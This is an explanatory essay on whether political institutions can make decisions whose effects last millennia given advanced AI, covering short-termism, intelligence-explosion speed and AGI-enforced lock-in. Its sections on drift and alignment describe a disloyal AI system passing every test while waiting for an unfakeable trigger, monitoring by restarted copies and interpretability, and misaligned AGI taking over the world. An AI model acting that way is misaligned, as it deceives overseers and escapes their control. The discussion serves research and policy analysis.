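# Can political institutions decide for the millennia that advanced AI may affect?

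## What would it mean to decide on a timescale of millennia?

Political institutions are the parliaments, governments, courts and agencies that make a society's binding decisions. The people who run them mostly hold office for a few years at a time. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill say that elected officials usually look two to five years ahead, and that official estimates of a law's cost typically stop after a few years or a decade. Yet some researchers argue that choices made about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the coming years or decades could settle features of society for thousands of years or longer. On that view, a cabinet with a mandate to run one country until the next election may also be choosing, intentionally or not, for hundreds of later cabinets, since a thousand years contains 250 four-year terms.

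John and MacAskill advocate longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is of tremendous moral importance. They hold that future people matter as much as present ones and will probably outnumber them by thousands or millions to one, since humanity would have hundreds of thousands of years left even if it lasted only as long as a typical species. Readers can see the mismatch without accepting any of this, because even someone who cares only about their own grandchildren would want to know whether anyone can later undo what a government does this year.

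### Consequences, horizons and institutions

"Deciding on a timescale of millennia" may mean that the decision's consequences last for millennia, that the decision-makers' planning horizon (how far ahead they take consequences into account) is that long, or that the institution itself survives long enough to see the decision through. Establishing one of these does not establish the others.

An ordinary piece of politics shows how far they can come apart. In 2014 the Australian government abolished the country's carbon tax. Boston (2014), in *Governing for the Future*, recounts that ministers called price-based measures neither necessary nor desirable for cutting emissions, and that the prime minister, Tony Abbott, opened a new coal mine later that year with talk of growth in "the years and decades to come". Decades, then, were about as far as the public case for coal went. The climate responds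 much more slowly. Boston puts the relevant timeframes for climate policy at centuries or millennia, and Thomas Hale, in a book on climate politics, likewise expects the effects of warming to last thousands of years. The federal parliament that voted for the repeal was 113 years old, and any later parliament was free to bring the tax back. So nobody involved planned for millennia and no institution of that age took part, but the extra emissions would have effects on that scale all the same. (How large those effects are is another matter, since one country's tax moves the global temperature very little.)

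Looking far ahead does not make a decision last, either. In 1983, Congress reformed US public pensions with quick tax rises and benefit cuts worth more than half a percent of national income in the years to 1989. Jacobs (2008), in *The Politics of When*, reports that official projections then showed the system staying solvent until 2060, a 77-year planning horizon that is remarkable for any legislature. By 2014, however, Boston was reporting that the main pension fund would run out of money around 2033, roughly 50 years after the reform.

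Boston observes that no authority survives across many generations with the power to enforce a lasting solution or hold later governments to account. Each government has to hope that its successors will be far-sighted too. A decision with consequences over millennia would therefore depend on a great many people who never agreed to it.

It also matters which part of the future one has in mind. Roser (2015), in *How long is long term?*, finds it astonishing that critics of short-sighted politics so rarely give a date. They often mean 2030 or 2050, and sometimes anything after the next election, whereas nuclear waste may require planning for tens of thousands of years. Hale calls climate change a "long problem", which *Long Problems*, a review of his book in Stanford Social Innovation Review, explains as a challenge that spans more than one human lifetime, a threshold far short of a millennium.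 Roser points out that most of today's voters have rational, self-interested reasons to care about the middle of this century, and the youngest people now alive have such reasons to care about its end. Concern for later times has to rest on ethics alone. Planning further ahead also does not always benefit the distant future. Some measures for adapting to climate change help people in the next few decades but add emissions that harm people after them. In such a case, a government that planned forty years ahead instead of four could leave people in the year 3000 worse off than if it had done nothing.

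### When a short horizon is reasonable

Political short-termism is the tendency of governments to prefer smaller benefits soon over larger benefits later, beyond what good reasons would justify. Without the last clause, every government that dealt with a flood before a pension deficit would count as short-termist.

The opposite of short-termism is policy investment, which means imposing costs now in return for larger social benefits later. The idea is central to Jacobs's book *Governing for the Long Term*, and his earlier comparison of pension reforms shows why the definition includes costs now. The United States made such an investment in 1977, when it enacted what was then its largest peacetime tax increase so that contributions would not need to rise again until 2029. The increase initially took more than 0.4 percent of national income a year. Britain's 1986 reform also reached far ahead,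 with cuts that would roughly halve spending on earnings-related pensions by 2033, but it mainly moved money from future pensioners to future taxpayers. Because people at the time gave up very little, the reform invested almost nothing, despite its horizon of nearly half a century.

Time preference, which is easy to confuse with the planning horizon, is how much less a person or institution values a benefit because it comes later. One finance ministry might publish figures for sixty years but give the sixtieth almost no weight, while another might weigh every year equally but end its tables at year ten. Both would neglect the year 2100, but lengthening the tables would change little at the first ministry because its time preference is so steep. John and MacAskill report that scholars broadly agree that political actors prefer nearer benefits simply because they are nearer, but agree little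 on how strong this preference is.

Uncertainty is the most general good reason for attending to the near term. Suppose that a programme would yield a benefit of 100 in a century's time, but has only a one in ten chance of working. Its expected value is 10, so a government that chooses a sure benefit of 20 today is not making a mistake, even if it cares about the people of the next century exactly as much as its own voters. John and MacAskill call this sort of discounting rational, and attribute it to ignorance of causes, of the future state of the world, of what future people will want, and of whether later governments will keep the commitment. (They acknowledge in a footnote that philosophers still dispute whether this is the best model of a rational long-term decision.) They distinguish it from errors such as assuming that the next threat will be like the last one. They suggest that decision-makers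 facing the new coronavirus may have relied on SARS and MERS as a guide rather than on the properties of the virus itself. Better information also reduces the rational discount, so a government that has not tried to get it has less excuse for citing uncertainty.

Urgent present needs are another reason. Caney, in *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, holds that a focus on the short term may be permissible "or even required". He imagines a choice between a policy that improves life now and leaves future people about as well off, and a policy that leaves the living considerably worse off so that later people do better still. A duty always to choose the second would favour people merely because they come later, which is hard to defend. González-Ricoy, in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, adds that passing some financial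 burdens on to our successors may be fair if we can safely expect them to be richer than we are. This argument does not apply to a risk that would leave them poor, or subject to a regime they could not remove.

Finally, there is the ability to correct decisions later. Boston describes governing for the long term as trial and error, in which officials try something, see what happens and adjust. A government that can do this has little reason to settle questions that its successors will understand better. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a similar argument about AI from a paper by RAND, an American research organisation. The paper recommends that the United States spend money now to preserve its options, because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go. RAND's aims include geopolitical advantage for one country as well as humanity's survival, so its list of options worth preserving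 is hardly neutral. But the strategy shows that keeping a choice open can itself be a policy investment that requires spending now.

None of these reasons covers everything that governments do. González-Ricoy argues that favouring the short term is wrongful when it wastes resources across time or breaches duties to future generations. As an example of waste, he cites an estimate that a dollar spent on preschool for disadvantaged African-American children returns $12.20 in long-term social gains, even after discounting those gains by 5 percent a year. Here the evidence is good and many of the beneficiaries are already alive. Caney puts more stress on living people, arguing that a government can be guilty of harmful short-termism towards its own citizens when it fails to protect their long-term interests. Weak climate policy is a harder case. Boston thinks it unwarranted to blame it on short-sightedness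 alone, given the many other obstacles, from uncertain impacts to the difficulty of getting all countries to act together.

Governments have reason to wait for better evidence about AI if they can correct their decisions later. On the lock-in argument, however, a decision, or a failure to decide, could close off the alternatives for good. (Lock-in is an event after which there is much less uncertainty about how some important feature of the long-run future will turn out.) A government that waited in such a case would use up the time in which the evidence could have made a difference. But it would also be unsure which decisions are of this kind, so it has reason to be cautious about both acting and waiting.

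### The problem of speed

Deciding for the distant future is already difficult, and AI may make it harder by leaving governments only months to make decisions with very long-lasting effects. Much of the discussion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use a less demanding definition, performance above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, so a forecast for AGI in their sense does not apply to the stricter one. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Their main premise is that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by humans, and that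 once the two amounts are comparable, research as a whole must speed up.

To show how this would affect politics, they replay the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a deadline of even 24 hours would have pushed them to a much riskier course.

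MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technological change could accelerate while people and procedures do not. If everything accelerated together, the same history would simply happen faster. They compare the situation to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Rules impose some of the delay. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance, and at tenfold speed those 15 days would contain 150 days' worth of new technology. Institutions would then face hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, without time for the trial and error on which they normally rely. The comparison is a thought experiment and does not show whether the acceleration will happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower progress in fields such as drug development, where experiments cannot be sped up.

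A more compressed version appeared in September 2026 in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which urges heads of government to prepare for years of AI progress arriving within months or less. The mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and help to build more capable successors, which speed up the research again. The paper relies partly on company figures. Anthropic, an AI developer, reported in August 2026 that its systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report on the paper, the signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the chief scientist of the AI developer OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic,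 all of whom signed in a personal capacity. Such people know the work at first hand, and some of them are building the systems in question.

If the claims about reach and pace are both right, advanced AI requires political institutions to decide quickly and with a very long view. These requirements conflict, because research, consultation and public deliberation, the usual ways of looking further ahead, take time. Preparation eases the conflict somewhat, because a government can do its slow thinking before it has to decide quickly. This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse want work on new institutions to begin now, and why the GovAI paper's signatories ask for contingency plans before any acceleration starts.

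Both claims about AI are disputed, and either could be wrong without the other. If decisions had to be fast but their effects were reversible, institutions would need little more than good crisis management. The problem would resemble nuclear waste disposal, which is difficult but leaves time to think, if the effects were lasting but decisions could be slow. InfoCom reports that the paper's own signatories accept that limits on computing hardware, work that resists automation and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* identifies lock-in, the idea that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, as one of the weakest points in its writer's own case that this century may be the most important in history, and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

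## Could choices about advanced AI have effects that last for millennia?

Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, could support his claim about lock-in only with informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman have since developed the idea in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that once AGI exists, people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim that this would be technically feasible, but say little about how likely it is. They also accept that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals its founders could never change.

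### Keeping a goal intact

To serve one goal for thousands of years, an institution needs a record of that goal, but written records leave most of it out. Finnveden and colleagues give the Bible as an example. Its writers still influence the world, but they did not write enough for anyone to find out what they would have thought about dilemmas created by later technology. A preserved mind could answer such questions. It might be a whole-brain emulation (a still hypothetical computer model that reasons as one particular person would) or an AGI that had spent a long time going through borderline cases with the founders. Founders could use either to preserve democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons or reverence for a particular religion, and the method would work equally well for good and bad goals.

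Computers make occasional errors, which would add up over a very long time unless redundant data were used to correct them. Suppose that each copy of a stored digit has a 1 percent chance of having flipped by the time a machine checks it, independently of the others. If the machine takes a majority vote of three copies, the result is wrong only if at least two have flipped, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. With five copies, the result is wrong about once in 100,000 times. More efficient codes do even better. According to the noisy-channel theorem in information theory, they can make the chance of error in a long message as small as one likes while using only a fixed multiple of the original storage space.

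Errors in computation are more troublesome, because a mistake in an early step can spoil everything after it. The machine can perform each step several times on different hardware and use the most common answer. For a computation of *w* operations, the hardware needed to hold the error rate constant grows in proportion to log *w*, so the total work grows as *w* log *w* instead of *w*. A computation of a trillion operations is a million times as long as one of a million operations, but the logarithm only doubles. The corrected version therefore takes two million times as much work, and length alone does not make it impractical.

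All of this assumes that errors occur independently, but a meteor that hits a computer would destroy every copy inside it. The institution would therefore keep copies in many places and replace any it lost, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all.

But a stored goal has no effect unless the AI systems that run the institution pursue it. Making them do so is the alignment problem, which nobody has solved. Finnveden and colleagues think the founders would need to solve only an easier version. Human-level systems would be enough, so the founders would not have to control anything far more intelligent than themselves. A dominant institution could also ban rival systems, which would allow its own to be slow and expensive and give it time to study how each one works. And the systems' values would only have to be close to the founders', since human successors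 would depart from them too.

The second point assumes that the institution is already dominant before it has reliable AI systems. Companies or states racing one another would fall behind if they moved slowly. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that if misaligned AGI spreads before the alignment problem is solved, there may be no time to solve it afterwards. They expect that misaligned AI systems would then rule the world, and that ordinary human politics would not resume. If they are right, this century's choices would have lasting effects even if alignment failed, though no government would have intended the result.

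### Preventing drift

Even an AGI with the right goal might not keep it. A system that acts in the world has to learn, and in humans, at least, learning can change values because they are mixed up with habits and beliefs. A gradual, unintended change in the goals that a person, institution or AI system pursues is called value drift. Error correction does not prevent it, because the goals may shift while the hardware works perfectly.

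Finnveden and colleagues propose organisational protections against drift. The institution keeps the original mind as a judge. When a difficult case arises, it starts a fresh copy, which has had no time to drift, and tells it only what it needs to know. Since the briefing might bias the judge, the institution starts several copies, presents the evidence to them in different orders and has them compare conclusions. Systems that do routine work return frequently to a tested state. Systems whose jobs require long experience work under supervisors with less exposure to whatever might have changed those systems. A majority vote among many similar systems removes random drift.

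A disloyal system could pass every test while waiting for a signal its testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. The proposed answer is to supervise systems whenever they meet such an input, and to develop tools that read their internal computations directly. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that it is uncertain how well such tools would work on future AI. The institution could also forbid its systems to consider an argument that kept unsettling the judges. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophical inquiry or all technological change to prevent situations the founders hadn't prepared for.

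An institution might thus have to stagnate to remain stable. If it kept asking what was right and acted on the answers, it might not preserve its founders' values at all. Finnveden and his co-authors think it possible that inquiring institutions would come to behave similarly even from very different starting points. In that case, the founders' choice of values would make a lasting difference only in institutions that refused to inquire.

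### Fending off disruption

Natural disasters are a fairly small part of the problem. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural causes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending or permanently crippling civilisation this century. If the risk stayed the same, it would be about 1 in 1,000 over a millennium. Over a million years it would reach 63 percent, so the claim that effects could last that long depends on an AI civilisation being much hardier than ours. They argue that it would be, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly through dust that blocks sunlight and kills plants, and machines with nuclear power could run without sunlight or plants.

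For human opponents, the argument assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then produce as many loyal AGI systems as it needed, even one to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, constant surveillance would cost about $88,000 a year per person, more than any state could pay for its whole population. But the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and if it fell tenfold per decade, the surveillance would cost under $900 a year per person after twenty years. Finnveden and his co-authors doubt that such close surveillance would be necessary. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

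They consider their arguments about storage and disruption solid, and those about alignment and drift somewhat less certain. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but admit that they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by giving up growth and new technology. They think stability for trillions of years is more likely than not to be feasible if no alien civilisation interferes, and say that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 percent. Stability for a few thousand years would require much less, so doubts about alien civilisations or the death of the sun hardly affect it.

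### Why earlier regimes fell

No past regime has come close to this kind of permanence. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the causes of past instability may not persist, and they discuss four of them.

Foreign powers ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Outsiders can also undermine a regime without fighting it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see richer and happier societies elsewhere. A world government would have no outsiders to threaten it in either way. The world has never had such a government, but this is weak evidence that it never will, since governing the whole planet has been technically possible for only a short time.

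The death of leaders is another cause of political change. Caplan believes that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Medicine might eliminate ageing, and AGI systems would not age. But Finnveden and his co-authors also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If that is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons, and ending ageing would not by itself extend their rule by much.

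New technology has shifted values too. Farming brought people together in large groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such shocks would end at technological maturity, when people have invented every major technology. They might stop mattering earlier if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could help a weak rival overtake it.

The last cause is rebellion. Many coups succeed because soldiers or police take part or stand aside, which loyal automated forces would not do. Without help from soldiers or police, rebels would have to overcome a far more powerful regime.

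For three of the four causes of instability (invasion, new technology and rebellion), the main reason to expect a decline is that one power dominates all others. The four causes therefore do not weaken independently. If no such power arises, most of them could continue to operate, even if every AI system is perfectly loyal to its owner.

MacAskill has also drawn on history to argue that openness gives way to rigidity. In *What We Owe the Future* he compared society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls it contentious to claim that history shows "early plasticity, later rigidity" or that society is especially plastic now. MacAskill's later case relies less on this pattern. He argues that technology may remove the things that have kept society changing. Society could then settle into one state, like a roulette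 ball that moves unpredictably until the wheel slows and then settles in one slot.

### Constitutions that AGI enforces

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill argues against the view that all our effects on the distant future "wash out", or fade until they no longer make a predictable difference. He looks for effects that could easily have gone otherwise, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change the future's expected value. Whether anyone can make such predictions is a separate difficulty. He calls this persistent path-dependence and prefers the term to "lock-in", which suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas some of the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change course at any time but never do.

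MacAskill's central example is a constitution that an AGI enforces. Suppose that after the arrival of AGI, one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It then either lets the AGI run the state or designs every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that encode what a neural network has learned, in several locations, and periodically loads the original version to check that the working systems still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court.

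One country could do the same at home without ruling the world, and the arrangement could last if the country kept its share of global power. Two countries could also bind each other by treaty, if each could inspect the other's military and police AI systems and confirm that those systems would obey the treaty. This would solve a problem states have long faced, which is that they cannot convince others that they, or their successors, will keep a promise. But such a treaty depends on future methods for reading an AI system's goals from its weights.

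Some of MacAskill's other mechanisms involve copying, designing or altering minds. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. If rulers could choose the preferences of the beings they create, most of whom MacAskill expects to be AI systems, they would not need surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel. A democracy could also preserve its values this way. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older generations die and newer ones with better views replace them, and moral progress may work similarly. A society that designed its successors to share its present morals would lose that source of progress. People might also alter their own minds, for instance by making themselves unable to doubt their religion or leave their party.

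Another mechanism is a strong defensive advantage, which lets whoever holds territory keep it without a world government or any attempt to preserve values. Castles and trenches gave defenders such an advantage only until attackers found a way to overcome it. But MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems would be easy to defend, because an attacker would have to move resources across many light years in plain view. The first distribution of star systems could then last indefinitely, whether it came about by a race, an auction or a treaty. In a footnote in Forethought's essay series *Better Futures*, he adds that fixed borders alone would not amount to lock-in, since ideas could still spread across them.

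MacAskill questions whether even human extinction would be certain to have lasting effects. He thinks it more than 50 percent likely that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived, and about 50 percent likely that aliens would eventually settle our region of space if nobody on Earth did. Together, these estimates imply a roughly one in four chance that the region stays empty. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect who lives there, and its value would depend on a judgement that human civilisation would be better than its replacements. MacAskill points out that anyone willing to make that judgement has little reason to refuse a similar comparison between two human futures, such as American and Chinese dominance.

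MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average, so he expects events before 2100 to settle about a third of the present uncertainty about how good the future will be. Standard deviation, the more familiar measure of spread, would fall by only about 18 percent. The estimate is a personal judgement without a model behind it, and it depends on other judgements. One is that the chance of an intelligence explosion beginning within ten years is over one in three, as he writes in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the paper.

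A reader's comment on the same summary, posted on a discussion forum as *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go*, offers a shorter argument that doesn't depend on a particular mechanism. Social change largely follows technological, economic and demographic change. All three will slow greatly after a burst of rapid growth, so social change will slow too. This conclusion is weaker than MacAskill's, because slow change adds up. If society changed at a hundredth of its present speed, a million years would still bring as much change as ten thousand years do now. But a thousand years would bring only as much as a decade does now, which is roughly slow enough for effects to persist for millennia.

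### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill thinks that limited control could grow into permanent control. Suppose the leaders of a world government can be fairly sure of keeping power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. If they can continue in this way, they have reached what he calls lock-in escape velocity. The means of permanent rule do not have to exist at the start. Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar path and add that the rulers would not have to decide at the outset which values to preserve.

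How long a regime is likely to last depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. The table below illustrates this with invented risks. In the first case, the regime faces a 10 percent risk of falling in every decade. In the second, it faces a 10 percent risk in each step, but the steps last 10, 20, 40 years and so on. In the third, the steps are the same as in the second, but the risk starts at 10 percent and halves with each step.

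| Time since the start | 10% risk per decade | 10% risk per step | 10% risk, halving each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (1 step) | 90% survive | 90% survive | 90% survive |
| 70 years (3 steps) | 48% | 73% | 83% |
| 1,270 years (7 steps) | about 1.5 in a million | 48% | 81% |
| 1.3 million years (17 steps) | practically none | 17% | 81% |

Forethought's *Better Futures* gives the general rule. Let *h*(*t*) be the yearly risk at time *t* that a regime which has survived so far will fall. Its chance of lasting until time *T* is then exp(−∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) d*t*). This chance stays above zero forever only if the integral remains finite as *T* grows, which requires *h*(*t*) to fall faster than 1/*t*. If the risk is a constant 10 percent per step, every regime eventually collapses, because each step spreads the same risk over twice as many years as the last and the yearly risk falls only in proportion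 to 1/*t*. If the risk halves with each step, the yearly risk falls roughly as 1/*t*², and the chance of survival levels off near 81 percent.

A regime can miss the condition for permanence and still have an almost even chance of lasting 1,270 years, so a concern about millennia does not require escape velocity in MacAskill's full sense. But the halving case is very demanding, because the regime's annual risk of falling would have to drop from about 1 in 100 at the beginning to about 1 in 400,000 by the seventh step, which lasts 640 years. MacAskill gives reasons why rulers would try to reduce the risk, and technologies that might help them, but he does not show that each period in power would lead to a longer and safer one. Rulers who have removed every threat they know of still face those they have not thought of, and a longer step leaves more time for such threats to appear.

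If the process is possible, the point of no return could come well before anyone can build an AGI-enforced constitution. MacAskill thinks the American founders may have already passed it. They wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into AGI-enforced institutions, the founders will have steered the long-term future. Until then, their influence depends on what others do, and a different winner could cancel it.

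### Immortality without stability

The economist Robin Hanson disputes that immortality would produce stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book, he observes that firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software does not age either, but it "consistently rots". He also argues that immortality does not lead to a takeover, since it is easy to imagine a world in which many immortal beings compete. Hanson concludes that MacAskill must be relying on a scenario in which a single AI system rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity combined, which Hanson considers unlikely.

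A reader commenting on the review explains why organisations might decay as living bodies do. The reader says that founders leave and whatever made the firm successful gets lost or diluted, and blames "arrogance, bureaucracy and complacency" for much of the rest of the decay.

Finnveden and colleagues, who wrote after Hanson's review, offer an answer to part of this. Firms lose their founders, but an AGI institution could restart its founders' stored minds at any time. It could also compare each working system with the original, which no human organisation can do. Their argument depends on these checks as well as on immortality.

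The comparison with software is harder to dismiss. A stored program stays the same, but it becomes useless as the machines, other programs and purposes around it change, and engineers who try to adapt it introduce new faults. A perfectly preserved goal could fail in the same way once the world no longer contained the things the institution's founders had in mind. The institution can let its judges reinterpret the goal, which makes drift possible, or it can stop the world from changing. Only an institution without serious rivals could stop change, because a state that gave up new technology while others continued to develop it would soon be weaker than they were. Preventing drift therefore depends on dominance, as preventing invasion and rebellion does.

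Hanson also points out that even a ruler of the whole Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is not really at issue. That is a fair correction to the most extreme claims, but a billion years is still a million millennia.

### Competition between powers

Karnofsky thinks competition is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. A government with complete control over its own society could still face attack from outside, and the threat alone could force it to change. He gives three reasons why competition might end anyway. The first society to develop AI that automates research might gain a lead of months that amounted to several centuries of technological progress. The major powers, aware of that danger, might divide up the galaxy and agree never to encroach on one another. Or settlements in space might be easier to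 defend than to attack. He says he is "far from confident" in his thinking about lock-in.

If competition continues, the long-run future might still be predictable, but nobody would have chosen it. One reader of Forethought's summary suggests that if several undying institutions with conflicting values fought one another, natural selection would resume, leaving the future no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. Hanson agrees that competition may eventually select some "fit" set of values, and accuses MacAskill of confusing this process with a takeover. Karnofsky describes a possible outcome in which the galaxy is full of ambitious and aggressive digital beings that do little except strive for resources.

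Under a dominant power, the values of whoever gained control would shape the future, but under lasting competition those values would disappear unless they helped their holders win. A government that wrote its ideals into an AI system would then have only as much lasting influence as its rivals allowed. The decision with lasting effects would be the earlier one about whether to let unrestrained competition determine the future. Karnofsky argues that this century would be exceptionally important even if it only determined whether the future would bring lock-in, predictable competition or real openness.

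His argument for that importance does not depend on lock-in. If AI leads to explosive technological progress but everything remains changeable for billions of years, this century would still be humanity's last chance to shape the transition to a world run by something very different from humans. But the transition could be momentous without fixing any particular outcome, so his argument does not support the claim that a government's choices will last.

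### Who would want permanence?

A regime that could last for millennia will do so only if somebody wants it to. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill advised against locking in today's best guesses forever, because that could preserve errors we cannot yet see. Many governments might agree. Karnofsky notes that elected officials generally see themselves as accountable to people whose lives they are trying to improve, not as guardians of an unchanging order.

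He nevertheless sees an asymmetry. A society that rejects lock-in can change its mind in any later year, whereas a few years under a government that wants lock-in could settle the matter permanently. Finnveden and colleagues make the same point in terms of probability. If there is a fixed chance each year that society enters a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 1 in 1,000 per year, the probability reaches 63 percent within a thousand years. The argument fails if the yearly chance keeps shrinking quickly enough, which is the escape velocity argument in reverse. An open society that steadily improved its safeguards might stay open forever. Finnveden and colleagues note that such a society would still have stabilised at least one thing, its protection against lock-in.

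They also give reasons why ordinary groups might want some permanence. Libertarians could want lasting limits on interference with individual freedom, and almost everyone might want a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. If AGI made wars and shifts of power happen much faster, leaders might need far more stable institutions just to survive to old age, and making those institutions last even longer could take little extra effort. MacAskill adds that people of any ideology can find it reckless to leave the future open, since their worst enemies might win control of it. He cites the long record of religious and political purges, from the Albigensian Crusade to Stalin's Great Terror, as evidence that rulers try to entrench themselves when they can. This record supports a prediction that some will try, but it is weaker evidence that they would aim at millennia, because most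 of those rulers were fighting opponents of their own time.

Attempts to prevent lock-in could also cause it. In his book, MacAskill favoured a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which humanity would debate its values before doing anything irreversible. He also favoured limits on how far one country could outgrow the others. Hanson objects that any central power strong enough to enforce these measures could also freeze values itself, and that MacAskill does not consider this risk. Hanson expects values to converge much faster under such a regulator than under competition.

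For a long time Hanson's main worry about world government was incompetence. In *Will World Government Rot?* he suggests that global governance could make the whole world system more prone to decay, and a regime that decays does not last. He later admits, in *Beware Competent World Govt*, that he had missed the most worrying case, a competent world government with bad values. His example is a government that adopts futarchy, his proposal for letting betting markets choose the policies that will best achieve an agreed goal. If the goal were sacred to its supporters and defined by outcomes far in the future, such a government would be unusually good at looking ahead and might avoid the collapse that has ended other governments.

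## Can the effects of such choices be foreseen?

Suppose a government knew that its choice between two rules for AI developers would shape society for ten thousand years, but had no idea which rule would make that society better. It would have good reason to pay for research, or to put off the choice if it could, but no reason to prefer either rule. A lasting effect can guide a decision only if someone can tell, at least roughly, whether it will be good or bad.

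The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether the far future's importance can make up for our poor ability to predict it. He thinks that ignorance limits us more than weakness does. An ordinary person who knew the objective chance of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's key people and institutions, and include enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade them to follow it. Such a person could almost certainly improve the far future. Nobody has that knowledge, and Tarsney finds it hard to name anyone who successfully predicted the effects of their own actions even centuries ahead. (The founders of family fortunes may be an exception.)

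### How quickly effects fade

Tarsney considers attempts to put the world into a better state that will then persist. Later events can cancel the effect of such an attempt by undoing it or by making it redundant. If a parliament bans a dangerous use of AI in 2027, a later parliament may repeal the ban. Even a permanent ban makes a difference for only 13 years if the country would otherwise have passed the same law in 2040. Tarsney's main example is human survival. A later catastrophe could undo the effect of saving humanity now, and that effect could become redundant if another intelligent species would otherwise have built a civilisation in our place.

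If events that would cancel an effect arrive at a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance that the effect still holds after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). At a rate of 1 percent, the chance after 1,000 years is e^(−10), or about 0.005 percent. At 0.1 percent, it is e^(−1), or about 37 percent. Cutting the rate tenfold thus makes the effect about 8,000 times as likely to last a millennium.

To see whether such chances can be worth paying for, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide the equivalent of about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on pandemics that could end civilisation would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by an amount *p*. He sets *p* at 2 in 100 trillion, assuming that all human labour over those thousand years could raise the chance by one percentage point and that $1 million buys two trillionths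 of that labour.

The clock in his model starts only when those thousand years are over, so *r* describes how stable civilisation will be after about the year 3000. If humanity stays on Earth and produces a constant value *v* each year until time *T*, the expected value of the research is

*p* × *v* × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−*rt*) d*t*,

which is close to *pv*/*r* when *T* is very large. If humanity settles other stars at a steady speed, the value produced each year grows roughly with the cube of time, because the settled region is an expanding sphere. The table below shows how much depends on *r*. The last two columns give the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

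| Yearly rate *r* | Effect holds after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | Value if humanity stays on Earth | Value if it settles other stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.005% | practically never | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 0.0012 | 33,000 |

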